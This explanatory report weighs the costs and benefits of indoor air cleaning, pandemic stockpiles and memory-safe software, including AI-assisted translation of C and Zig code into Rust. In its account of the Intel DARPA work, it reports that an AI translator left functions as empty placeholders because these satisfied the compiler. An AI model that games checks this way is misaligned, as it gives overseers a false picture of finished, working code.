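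### What the equipment would have to achieve

If each of about 160 million American workers has three respiratory infections a year, and each infection costs $300 in lost work and treatment, the total is $144 billion a year. A 10% reduction would be worth about $14 billion. The $300 is an assumption, roughly a day's pay plus minor expenses. Including deaths and long illnesses would raise it, while accounting for the many people who work through a cold would lower it.

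For a particular building, the cost of the equipment matters as much. Hay and colleagues put the price of a HEPA unit at $323, plus $36 a year for electricity and $83 a year for replacement filters. With the purchase price spread over five years, each unit costs about $184 a year. In the communal rooms of the English trial, each unit supplied 160 cubic metres of clean air an hour. At that rate, a 270-cubic-metre office would need ten units to gain six air changes an hour, which would cost about $1,800 a year.

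Far-UVC could cost about the same. If a lamp costs $1,500 to buy and install, uses 15 watts and lasts 10,000 hours, or five years of office use, it would cost about $305 a year, including about $5 for electricity. One of the Danish care homes used a lamp for every 16 square metres of common room. At that density the office would need six lamps, which would also cost about $1,800 a year.

The table shows what share of all the occupants' infections the equipment would have to prevent to pay for itself. The classroom and office figures assume six extra air changes, and the care home figure assumes the 15 HEPA units in Hay and colleagues' budget. Each infection costs more in care homes because about one in seven residents who fell ill in Abdul Khadar and colleagues' trial went to hospital.

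| Setting | Infections per year | Assumed cost per infection | Equipment cost per year | Break-even reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with 10 workers | 30 | $300 | $1,800 | 20% |
| Classroom with 19 children | 114 | $150 | $1,700 | 10% |
| Care home with 35 residents | 36 | $1,000 | $2,800 | 8% |

Cleaning the air is most worthwhile in crowded rooms because the cost depends on the volume of air, while the benefit depends on the number of people. In care homes, the 8% reduction that Hay and colleagues estimated would just cover the cost, but their trial was too imprecise to rule out either a reduction four times as large or an increase.

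The result depends most on where people catch their infections. If clean air prevents 75% of the infections that office workers catch from shared office air, those infections must make up at least 27% of their total for the equipment to break even. That seems high, because a full-time worker spends about 24% of the week at work and many adults catch colds from their children. A more powerful lamp wouldn't help much, because even if it prevented every infection caught from office air, those infections would still have to make up 20% of the total. Cheaper lamps would help more, because at $300 each, the six would cost about $390 a year and would break even by preventing 4% of the workers' infections rather than 20%.

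Filters also remove smoke and dust, which ultraviolet light does not. *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial* (Simona, Bartell and Vieira, 2025) found 40% less fine-particle pollution in Los Angeles classrooms with HEPA filters than with ordinary ones. The difference was only 0.6 micrograms per cubic metre, but the benefit would be larger in places with dirtier air. Any of this equipment would be worth more in a pandemic, provided it was already installed and working.

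### Skin, eyes and ozone

Each person's far-UVC exposure from the Danish lamps had to stay below 23 millijoules per square centimetre per day. At the average intensity in one home's common rooms, 1.27 microwatts per square centimetre, skin facing the light would reach that limit in about five hours, so the installers tilted the lamps, ran them intermittently and modelled where people would sit. American industrial hygienists recommend a limit several times higher, which would allow brighter light. Kristensen and colleagues cite evidence that far-UVC within the limits is safe for skin and eyes, but few people have spent years under these lamps.

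Far-UVC also turns some of the oxygen in the air into ozone, which irritates the lungs. From the amount of 222-nanometre light that oxygen absorbs, an average intensity of 1.27 should produce about 9 parts per billion of ozone an hour. The level settles where production equals removal:

**Added ozone = production per hour / (air changes per hour + removal by surfaces per hour)**

The lamps would add about 2 parts per billion of ozone to a room with one air change an hour, where walls and furniture remove ozone at a rate of three per hour. They might add 4 in a poorly ventilated room with few absorbent surfaces. The World Health Organization's eight-hour guideline is about 50 parts per billion. Kristensen and colleagues' first measurements were below their monitor's detection limit, so a small rise is still possible. They note that most existing measurements come from small, unoccupied spaces,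 and they plan to publish a fuller assessment.

Ozone also reacts with fragrances, such as the lemon scent in cleaning products, to form formaldehyde and very fine particles. More ventilation and unscented cleaners reduce the problem, and activated carbon filters can remove ozone. Dimming the lamps may be the simplest remedy. In the earlier example with a 20% risk, far-UVC that added 70 equivalent air changes would cut the risk to 0.6%. At a quarter of the brightness, the risk would be 2.3% and the lamps would produce a quarter as much ozone.

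### Why buildings change slowly

Someone who buys an air filter or a lamp can't easily tell whether it is preventing infections. The American heating engineers' society ASHRAE published a standard for infectious aerosols in 2023, but it is voluntary unless a building code adopts it. The Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency both have a regulatory role, depending partly on the maker's health claims. *Whole-Room Microbial Reduction Devices* (Martonicz, 2026) reports that an expert panel warned hospitals to check a device's regulatory status themselves rather than rely on the vendor. A building owner may reasonably worry that an eye injury from a lamp would lead to a lawsuit, while an infection that the lamp could have prevented would not.

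The owner also pays for equipment whose benefits go mostly to others. A landlord who installs lamps saves the tenant's company some sick days, spares the workers' families some colds and lowers insurers' costs, but may not be able to charge higher rent for these benefits without good evidence that the lamps work. Manufacturers have little reason to pay for that evidence, since a large trial would also help their competitors. In Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025), the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity argues that no company can afford to meet the standard of proof that cautious health institutions expect. Blueprint released a plan in March 2025 to coordinate the research.

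Public money has begun to fill part of the gap. ARPA-H, an American health research agency, funds a programme called BREATHE to develop buildings that detect and remove airborne pathogens (ARPA-H, *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality*). One team has been promised up to $39 million and will test portable air cleaners in classrooms (Casey, 2026, *How to Improve Indoor Air Quality in K-12 Classrooms*). The programme's sensors could be as useful as its cleaning equipment, because Sun and colleagues note that no low-cost sensor can yet detect viruses in the air. If a trial found no benefit, researchers could use such a sensor to tell whether the air was still contaminated or people were catching their infections elsewhere.

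## What do stockpiles buy, and when are they wasted?

A stockpile is a store of masks, drugs or equipment bought before an emergency because factories could not supply enough during one. An air cleaner can prevent a few colds every winter, but a mask in a warehouse has almost no everyday benefit, and it slowly deteriorates. Its owner pays for storage every year and eventually has to replace it. The stockpile is a form of insurance, and it is wasted if the stock has expired when an emergency comes or doesn't suit that emergency.

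### Masks for essential workers

Some biosecurity researchers would start with elastomeric respirators, which are reusable rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. A good mask blocks anything that spreads through the air, including new pathogens that stored drugs may not work against. In the "four pillars" proposal, protective equipment therefore comes first, followed by buildings that keep pathogens out, early detection, and drugs and vaccines developed once the pathogen is known. Masks are compared there by their protection factor, the ratio of particles outside the mask to particles inside. A factor of 100 means 1% get in.

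| Type | Protection factor | Price | Cost per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Elastomeric half-mask | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator with a fan | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

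On these figures, a worker would use about 90 N95 masks in six months, costing $45 to $90 in total. One elastomeric mask costs about the same or less, takes up far less warehouse space and protects better. Hospitals reached a similar conclusion when the N95s they had bought for the 2009 influenza pandemic began to expire. Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables* reports that the Veterans Administration, which runs hospitals for US veterans, bought 180,000 elastomeric masks.

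The four-pillars proposal would equip the workers who run power plants, water systems and hospitals with masks while most people stayed at home. Estimates of how many such workers the United States needs to keep its infrastructure from collapsing range from 12 to 45 million.

The proposal's main technical argument is that the protection from two masks multiplies. If an infected worker's mask lets out 1% of the particles and a colleague's mask lets in 1% of those, the colleague inhales one particle in 10,000. This works only if the masks filter exhaled air, and many elastomeric masks have a valve that lets it out unfiltered. The masks must also fit, and people must keep them on. If two colleagues take their masks off together for 5% of their shared time, perhaps to eat lunch, their overall protection falls from a factor of 10,000 to about 20, because nearly all the exposure now happens during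 that time. Advocates reply that people would be careful if infection meant certain death. They may be right, but without AI, a pandemic that kills one person in a hundred is much more likely than one that kills everyone infected, and people would have less reason to be careful.

### Three severe scenarios

Patel and colleagues at RAND examined whether physical defences could protect the United States in three near-worst cases. Against a fast, lethal virus, they recommend elastomeric masks for all vital workers and at least 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour in their workplaces. A virus that spreads before anyone has symptoms would also require sequencing aircraft waste and nasal swabs. The hardest case is a pathogen that multiplies in soil or dust. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules, might do this. People would then need sealed suits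 and shelters with filtered air, and the researchers recommend building and testing prototypes before any large purchase.

In the fast scenario, infections double every 3.43 days. One infection becomes 8 million, half of an estimated 16 million vital workers, after about 23 doublings, or 79 days. Even an extremely quick vaccine would take 130 days from the first death, so masks and clean air would have to protect workers in the meantime. Patel and colleagues calculate the protection required as:

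**P_in × P_out × A ≥ 100,000 per hour**

P_in and P_out are the masks' protection factors for air breathed in and out, and A is the number of equivalent air changes per hour. The 100,000 figure assumes an infected person who emits 10,000 infectious units an hour and a worker with very high exposure, such as 1,000 hours in a hospital with one infected person per 100 cubic metres. If masks achieve a factor of 200 in each direction, the two factors multiply to 40,000, and the workplace needs 2.5 equivalent air changes per hour to reach 100,000. If masks achieve a factor of 100 in each direction, it needs ten.

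This target limits the most exposed workers to an average of one infectious unit over the whole outbreak. By the Wells-Riley equation, about 63% of them would still become infected. Reducing their risk to 10% would take roughly 24 air changes per hour. Most vital workers would be much less exposed, so the target might still meet the study's goal of keeping more than half of them healthy.

In this scenario, the study assumes a nearly ideal response, in which the government acts immediately after the first death, everyone complies, workers never remove their masks indoors at work, and nobody misses work out of fear or to care for a relative. Patel and colleagues chose these assumptions to isolate the question of equipment. They suggest a practical test that would give masks and air cleaners to some military barracks but not others. If ordinary respiratory infections spread in the protected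 barracks too, the equipment would surely fail against something worse.

### The price of the insurance

Buying 40 million elastomeric masks at $50 each would cost $2 billion, or $200 million a year if they last ten years. The stockpile breaks even if, when needed, it prevents a loss equal to its yearly cost divided by the yearly chance of need. That loss is $20 billion at a 1% chance and $200 billion at 0.1%.

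The ten-year life may be optimistic. The four-pillars proposal claims that the masks can last more than ten years in storage, but Patel and colleagues give five to ten years for the facepiece and only two to five for the filters. Storage and staff also add to the cost. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit of the American national stockpile, found that about a third of the stockpile's spending in recent years went on costs other than products. The table shows how these assumptions change the result. Its last row uses Patel and colleagues' lower estimates of the number of workers and the price.

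| Purchase | Cost per year | Loss to avert at a 1% yearly chance | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million masks at $50, lasting ten years | $200 million | $20 billion | $200 billion |
| The same, with a third of spending on storage and staff | $300 million | $30 billion | $300 billion |
| 40 million masks at $50, lasting five years | $400 million | $40 billion | $400 billion |
| 16 million masks at $25, lasting five years | $80 million | $8 billion | $80 billion |

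The United States lost perhaps $3.5 trillion of output to COVID-19. At a 2% yearly chance of another such pandemic, the low end of Madhav and colleagues' estimate, the first purchase in the table would pay for itself by averting $10 billion, or 0.3%, of a loss that size. It therefore looks like a good no-regret investment if a reasonable number of workers would wear the masks in a pandemic like COVID-19. If they would wear them only when society was near collapse, the masks are far less likely to be used, and the case for buying them depends much more on one's view of the risk from engineered pathogens.

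Air cleaners for the same workplaces would cost another $500 million to $1 billion, but they could run every winter in the meantime.

### How the American stockpile ran out of masks

The US government has kept a national stockpile since the late 1990s, originally for chemical and biological attacks. During the 2009 influenza pandemic it sent out 85.1 million N95 masks, according to Domestic Preparedness. Manufacturers urged the government to replace them, but The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* reports that it largely failed to. By December 2019 the stockpile held 12.6 million.

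Lack of money was one reason. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023) found that the budget had stayed roughly flat while Congress kept adding responsibilities. Every new drug added to the stockpile must also be replaced each time it expires. For 2022, officials estimated that they needed $1.8 billion to maintain the inventory and add newly developed products, but the stockpile received $845 million.

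Another reason was that managers gave priority to products that nobody else would buy, a policy that seemed sensible in normal times. GAO found that products for anthrax and smallpox accounted for about three-quarters of purchases between 2015 and 2021, excluding those made with emergency COVID-19 funds. Hospitals could buy masks on the open market, so from 2015 to 2019 the government made no stockpile purchase of protective equipment above $1 million. But a product that is easy to buy in an ordinary year can become impossible to get in a pandemic, when every hospital wants it and producing countries ban exports. American hospitals made the shortage worse by holding as little stock as possible, and most states had no stockpiles of their own.

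Officials had some warning. A national exercise in August 2019 predicted that foreign factories could not meet American demand in an influenza pandemic, but the report did not come out until January 2020. The expert group that advised on purchases had stopped meeting in 2018 during a reorganisation, so managers were still relying on a 2016 review. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile shipped 90% of its relevant inventory within two weeks. The HHS Office of Inspector General considers this distribution effective, but the shipments included only 12 million N95s, fewer than one for each of Patel and colleagues' 16 million vital workers.

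The government then bought heavily, and by February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95s, more than double its goal of 300 million for a 90-day supply. It also held 158,000 ventilators, up from 19,000. GAO reports that officials expected to pay $111 million a year to store and maintain the ventilators, or about $700 each.

### A drug of disputed value

Buyers may also stockpile a drug without knowing how well it works. Many governments stored oseltamivir, an influenza drug sold as Tamiflu, after bird flu spread in the mid-2000s, and Britain had spent £424 million on it by 2013. In 2014 a review by Tom Jefferson and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, used the manufacturer's full trial reports, which researchers had spent years trying to obtain. It found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms in adults by about 17 hours, caused nausea and vomiting,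 and did not clearly reduce hospital admissions.

Joanna Dobson and colleagues, indirectly funded by the manufacturer, Roche, reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Lancet* in 2015. Among patients with confirmed influenza, they found that 0.6% of those on the drug went to hospital, compared with 1.7% of the others. A 2023 pooled analysis again found no clear reduction in admissions. Most of the trials studied people with seasonal influenza who had a low risk of dying, so the trials are poor evidence of how many lives the drug would save in a severe pandemic.

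The purchase could have been worthwhile even though the drug's benefit was uncertain. If the British stock lasted ten years, it cost £42 million a year. If influenza pandemics occur every 30 years on average, the stockpile would break even by averting about £1.3 billion in losses per pandemic, or roughly 640 deaths at £2 million per life. A drug with a small effect on mortality could achieve that. But the government could have had much better evidence before buying, because the unpublished trial reports already existed.

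### Buying in a panic

Britain's purchases of protective equipment in 2020 show the cost of buying too late. The health department bought £13.6 billion of it and later wrote off £9.9 billion, according to official audit figures in Civil Service World. It planned to dispose of nearly all that remained. The chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2023) gave a higher figure of £14.9 billion, which included other medical stock.

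These totals include several kinds of loss. BBC News' *Covid-19* breaks down the first £8.7 billion:

- £4.7 billion because market prices had fallen since the purchase
- £2.6 billion for equipment that the health and care sector could not use
- £750 million for equipment that passed its expiry date
- £673 million for equipment that was unusable

More than half of this write-off was therefore a fall in price. A mask bought for three times its later price could still protect a nurse. Wormald (2022), a letter from the department's permanent secretary to Parliament's health committee, responds to questions about a different problem. The committee had asked why over 20% of the equipment was unsuitable for health and social care. Poor record-keeping made matters worse. The National Audit Office found that the department could not get at 5 billion items, which had cost £2.9 billion, because they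 were in shipping containers.

The health secretary defended the purchases in *DHSC Update* (Javid 2022), citing fierce competition in the world market and the delivery of more than 17.5 billion items to front-line workers. Once the pandemic had begun, buying too much was probably a smaller mistake than running out, but avoiding high prices required buying earlier. If a similar pandemic has a 2–3% chance each year, a stockpile that prevented a £4.7 billion loss of this kind would be worth £94 million to £141 million a year in avoided losses alone.

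Canada has had trouble managing the supplies left over after the panic. Its auditor general reported in October 2026 that the country had written off more than C$331 million in expired or damaged supplies from its national stockpile, according to CityNews' *Ottawa says it lost $2M from emergency drug stockpile after freezer malfunction* (2026). The total included C$22 million of drugs spoiled in two freezer incidents. Rebel News' *Public Health Agency wrote off $331 million in supplies* (2026), from a partisan outlet that quotes the audit at length, adds that the stockpile held 162.5 million N95s against a target of 6 million. About three-quarters of the stockpile's protective equipment will expire by March 2027.

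Canada's target looks low. The American goal of 300 million N95s is nearly one per person, and Canada would need about 36 million to match it. Even by that standard, Canada had more than four times as many as it needed, and because it bought so many at once, most will expire at about the same time. Buying a fifth of a five-year stock each year would avoid this and give manufacturers steady orders between pandemics.

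### Using the stock before it expires

Rotating stock through hospitals reduces waste, but it can prevent expiry only if hospitals would normally use the whole stock within its shelf life. If they normally use 10 million masks a year and a mask lasts five years, they can keep at most 50 million fresh. Part of any larger reserve will expire, even with perfect rotation. Canada distributed C$27 million of supplies in a year from a stockpile worth over C$1 billion. At that rate, emptying it would take about 40 years.

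Rotation also costs money. US officials told GAO that paying a supplier to store and rotate stock made sense for an expensive drug with a short shelf life, but generally cost more than ordinary storage for protective equipment. Elastomeric masks are particularly hard to rotate because few hospitals use them every day. But they last a long time and protect against many pathogens, whereas a smallpox vaccine is easy to justify only if smallpox or a closely related virus is a serious threat.

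One American programme stores products with large everyday markets. In 2025 President Trump ordered the health department to revive a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work, and aim for a six-month supply for essential drugs. BioSpace's *Big Pharma Tight-Lipped on Details of API Stockpile Deals* (2026) reports that three companies then agreed to donate ingredients as part of wider deals on drug prices and tariffs. The donations included 3.5 tons of an antibiotic and at least 6.5 tons of apixaban, a common blood thinner.

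Patients take apixaban every day, so manufacturers could in principle use the oldest material and replace it. The reserve could help in a pandemic, in a trade dispute or after a factory fire. But someone would still have to turn raw ingredients into medicines during the emergency. Some of the donated apixaban will apparently arrive as finished tablets, which would be quicker to use. The companies have kept many terms of the agreements private.

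## How much do memory-safe languages and secure design reduce software attacks?

Better-built software can save work every week, while a stockpile helps only in an emergency. Much of the code in phones, browsers and operating systems is in C and C++, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) attributes roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and the Chrome browser to these memory errors. A memory-safe language prevents most such errors. Switching to one is an example of secure by design, the principle that software makers, not users, should remove whole classes of flaws before release.

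### How a memory error works

A computer's memory is like a long row of numbered boxes, each holding one character or a small number. Wallach describes a short C program that checks a password. It sets aside eight boxes for whatever the user types. A nearby box holds a 0, which the program changes to 1 if the password is correct. But the program copies the typed text without checking its length, so a long entry can spill into that box and replace the 0. The program treats any value other than 0 as a correct password, so it lets the user in. Checking the length would prevent this, but in a million lines of code somebody will eventually forget to do it.

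Programs can also read too far in memory. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014, affected the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. An attacker could send a server a short message labelled as a long one, and the server would reply with the message plus whatever came after it in memory, which could include passwords. A third kind of error, called use after free, occurs when one part of a program keeps using memory that it has already given back and that now holds something else.

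The programming language Rust prevents the first two errors with bounds checks. Each list has a known length, and the program stops if it tries to go past the end. Ownership rules prevent the third error. Every piece of data has exactly one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished with it. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, but at any one time either several can read it or one can change it, and none can keep it longer than the owner does. The compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a working program, rejects code that breaks the ownership rules.

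Java and Python are memory-safe too, but they clean up memory while the program runs, which makes them less suitable for operating systems. Rust is about as fast as C. It lets programmers mark a block of code as "unsafe", for example to control hardware, but they must then avoid some memory errors themselves in that block.

### Google's experience with Android

The best field evidence comes from Android. Its memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% over about the same period. The share dropped below 20% in 2025, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

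These figures also imply that total vulnerabilities fell much less than memory errors did. The total went from about 293 to at most 208, a drop that could be as small as 29%, while memory errors fell by more than three-quarters. Other kinds of flaw may have become more common, or researchers may have looked harder for them.

The difference between languages is much larger. Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One vulnerability is a tiny sample, but even the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

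That one flaw was in unsafe Rust code in a library that reads images. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Google caught the flaw before any public release, and another layer of protection in Android would have turned an attack into a crash.

Vander Stoep also reported that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

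These figures are all one company's own data, and it didn't assign projects to the two languages at random. Many of the same engineers worked in both, which makes the comparison fairer, but teams may have chosen Rust for self-contained new projects and kept C++ for complicated old ones. That could explain much of a 25% difference in review time. Rust code is also newer, so researchers and attackers have had less time to find its flaws. Even if they had found only one in ten so far, the density of flaws would still be 500 times lower than in C and C++. Selection is very unlikely to account for a difference that large, especially since the compiler is designed to block these errors.

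### Why it can be enough to change only new code

Google wrote more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and made it work alongside the old C++, rather than rewriting everything. This reduces the total number of memory-safety flaws because engineers keep finding and fixing flaws in the old code, and the new code adds too few to replace them.

Suppose a program's engineers fix a fifth of its remaining memory errors each year, while new C code adds 200. The total settles at 1,000, where fixes and additions balance. If the engineers then write all new code in Rust, additions almost stop, and the total falls to 328 after five years and 107 after ten, without anyone rewriting the old code. Android's decline was faster, at about 26% a year from 2019 to 2024, even though Google was still adding C++ code. Google's other defences probably contributed.

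However, old code improves only if somebody examines it. A small library maintained by one volunteer may keep a serious flaw for decades. Rewriting is most valuable for code that is widely used, rarely examined and exposed to data from strangers. Parsers, the parts of programs that read incoming files and messages, are an obvious place to start. Wallach says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of published vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Google has replaced Chrome's parsers for web fonts and two common file formats.

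### The third that remains

If memory errors make up 70% of severe flaws and a rewrite in a memory-safe language removes 95% of those errors, the rewrite removes 66.5% of severe flaws and leaves about a third. The 70% figure applies only to software written in C and C++, so a company whose programs are already in Java or Python would gain very little.

The remaining flaws include logic errors, in which a program runs as written but its author's reasoning was wrong. The Log4j vulnerability of 2021 exposed systems around the world, even though Log4j is written in Java, a memory-safe language. Memory-safe languages also don't stop attackers who use a stolen password, as in the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, or who compromise a supplier. In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and customers installed it.

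Removing two-thirds of a system's flaws may prevent less than two-thirds of attacks, because an intruder may need only one flaw. If a system has six usable flaws on average, scattered at random, there is a 99.8% chance that it has at least one. Cutting the average to two lowers that chance only to about 86%. If the average starts at one, cutting it by two-thirds lowers the chance from 63% to 28%. Memory safety therefore helps most where other defences have already made flaws rare. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) acknowledges that attackers can also switch to other methods, such as tricking employees.

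Other secure-by-design measures address some of these routes. A maker can ship a device without a default password, require a second proof of identity at login, or give programmers database tools that never treat a user's text as a command. These measures are often cheaper than changing languages, but there is less evidence about how many attacks they prevent.

### How AI changes the cost of conversion

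Rewriting old code has usually been too expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite one billion lines, or $1,000 per line. He manages *TRACTOR* (Translating All C to Rust), a programme at the US military research agency DARPA that aims to automate the work and match the quality of a skilled Rust programmer. Six teams began in June 2025, using different mixtures of AI and traditional program analysis, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests their results.

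The Great Refactor proposes a nonprofit that would spend about $100 million using AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030. A daily.dev summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article lists raising the money among the project's remaining challenges.

One large conversion has already cost less than that per line. Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, was written mostly in Zig, which leaves memory management to the programmer as C does. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of an AI model translated its 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May, supervised by one engineer. At list prices the work cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. At $250,000 each, they would have cost $1.40 per line, so the trillion-dollar estimate must either include much more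 than translation or be far too high for code like Bun's.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used, so he has an interest in the project looking successful. Other teams had more mixed results, as the table shows.

| Project | Code translated | Cost of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner | 535,496 lines of Zig | $165,000 | Passed Bun's whole test suite; 19 known new faults, since fixed |
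| Wang and colleagues | Six C programs of 6,000–23,000 lines | $460–1,780 each | Passed all supplied tests, but only 62–92% of unseen ones |
| Arvinte and Cornelius, small projects | 80 C projects of 150–3,000 lines | Not reported | 75 passed all their tests |
| Arvinte and Cornelius, large project | 112,000 lines of C | About $2,500 | Compiled, but some commands crashed at once |

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes translating interpreters, programs that run other programs. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) reports an Intel team's work in the DARPA programme. The team's large project had no tests to guide the AI, and the AI left some functions as empty placeholders because these satisfied the compiler. Repairing one important command took another $6.50 in AI fees and eight hours of a person's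 time.

### Does the copy do what the original did?

A compiler can show that safe Rust code is free of most memory errors, but developers mostly rely on tests to check that the code calculates the right answer. Bun had unusually good tests, with more than 60,000 of them making about 1.4 million checks on Linux. They were written in a separate language, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions, and Sumner confirmed that the team had not skipped or deleted any. Two more copies of the AI reviewed each change. They saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner also read much of the code himself.

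Some mistakes still got through. In one case, Zig and Rust had nearly identical commands for checking an assumption, but Rust removes its command, and any code inside it, from the finished product. As a result, a feature that worked in the developers' test builds broke for users.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects that the test suite had already missed many bugs in the old code, so it can't be relied on to check a million new lines that no person has fully reviewed (Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*). He has a long-running dispute with Sumner, but this is a good objection. The compiler partly addresses it, because the tests no longer have to catch memory errors in safe code. But they still have to catch every accidental change in behaviour, and passing tests can overstate success. In Wang and colleagues' work, translations that passed every test the AI could see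 failed between 8% and 38% of the tests it had never seen. Sumner reports no comparable set of hidden tests.

The port did not remove every memory error either. About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Random Chaos describes a bug report showing that one of these blocks let ordinary "safe" code use memory after the program had freed it. The developers have since added a tool that looks for such errors and fixed several more, according to *2026 W20* (2026), a weekly summary of changes. Prisma, a database company that runs customers' programs on Bun, still found that the Rust version behaved better than the stable release it had been testing, though it said the unsafe code needed auditing.

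Few old programs have tests as thorough as Bun's. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writes that a similar rewrite would take an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on AI without knowing how well it will work. The neglected libraries that the Great Refactor most wants to protect often lack both the engineer and the tests. AI can write some of the missing tests. Arvinte and Cornelius had a model write tests for 68 small C libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. The tests exercised about 88% of the possible paths through the code on average, and guided translation as well as expert-written tests did. But tests based on the old program's behaviour don't show whether that behaviour was intended.

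### Proof instead of tests

Formal verification provides much stronger evidence that a program is correct than testing does. Engineers write a mathematical description of what the program should do, then prove that the code meets it for every possible input. A test of a sorting program might try a thousand lists, whereas a proof covers all lists.

Proving software correct is expensive. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that an Australian team proved correct in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At $250,000 per person-year, that comes to about $575 per line, nearly 2,000 times the per-line price of translating Bun. A proof also establishes only that a program meets its written description, so if engineers forget to state that a bank transfer must not create money, a verified program might still create it.

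Rust makes it somewhat easier to prove that code is correct because the compiler has already established many facts about memory. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025) describes a $5 million DARPA award to a team that wants to combine AI translation with formal verification. If AI makes proofs much less work, verification could become practical beyond small, critical components such as encryption libraries.

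### The everyday return

The Great Refactor estimates that translating 100 million lines of code into memory-safe languages would save about $2 billion. It assumes that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. The average vulnerability therefore costs $24,000 in attacks, on top of the everyday cost of fixing it. None of these figures depends on AI helping attackers.

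If removing a memory error saves $27,000, the project would have to remove about 74,000 of them to save $2 billion, or 740 per million lines. That is close to the historical density of memory errors in Android, but developers may already have fixed many of the flaws in old libraries. The table shows how many memory errors per million lines translation must spare people from dealing with to break even.

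| Cost of translation | Counting repairs only | Counting repairs and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| $0.31 per line, as for Bun | 103 | 11 |
| $1 per line, as in the Great Refactor | 333 | 37 |
| $1,000 per line, the older estimate | 333,000 | 37,000 |

Translation could never pay for itself at the older price. At $1 per line it probably does, if the benefits include preventing attacks. Code that began with 1,000 errors per million lines and lost a fifth of them each year would still have 107 after ten years, well above the 37 needed to justify translation. If the benefits include only savings on repairs, translation would pay for itself only at about Bun's price. These thresholds are too low because they leave out the cost of reviewing the new code and persuading people to use it. If the translation introduces new vulnerabilities, they would also offset some of the benefit of removing old ones.

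The case for writing new code in Rust is stronger. At Android's historical rate of memory errors per line, an engineer who writes 10,000 lines a year would avoid about ten errors by using Rust, saving $30,000 in repairs. If learning Rust takes a month, or about $21,000 for an engineer who costs $250,000 a year, the training would pay for itself in the first year. For code that faces fewer attacks and less scrutiny than Android, the saving would be smaller and might take several years to cover the training.

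Users may notice fewer crashes too. The old version of Bun leaked about 3 megabytes of memory each time a developer used it to package a program. After 2,000 rounds it was using 6.7 gigabytes, compared with 0.6 for the new version. Sumner also reports a 2–5% gain in speed, although Kelley replies that Zig already offered the technique responsible. Translation can also make programs slower. In Wang and colleagues' study, most translated programs took longer to run, typically by 28–51%. Rust programs can also stop abruptly when they encounter a value the programmer did not expect, which contributed to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

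### What governments ask for

American policy has relied mostly on nonbinding guidance. In December 2023 the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and several partners urged software makers to publish plans for moving to memory-safe languages. In October 2024 CISA and the FBI warned makers of software for critical infrastructure to have such a plan by the start of 2026. CISA and the NSA argued for these languages again in June 2025.

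CISA's secure-by-design pledge, which 68 companies signed at its launch in May 2024, was also voluntary. Signatories promised to work towards seven goals within a year, including wider use of multi-factor login, fewer default passwords, and a measurable reduction in at least one class of vulnerability. Each company could choose the class, so signing is little evidence that a company worked on memory safety.

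From 2022, the White House budget office required federal agencies to buy software only from makers that attested to secure development practices. It withdrew that rule in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what to ask for. A 2023 national strategy proposed making software companies liable for careless security, but Congress has not passed such a law.

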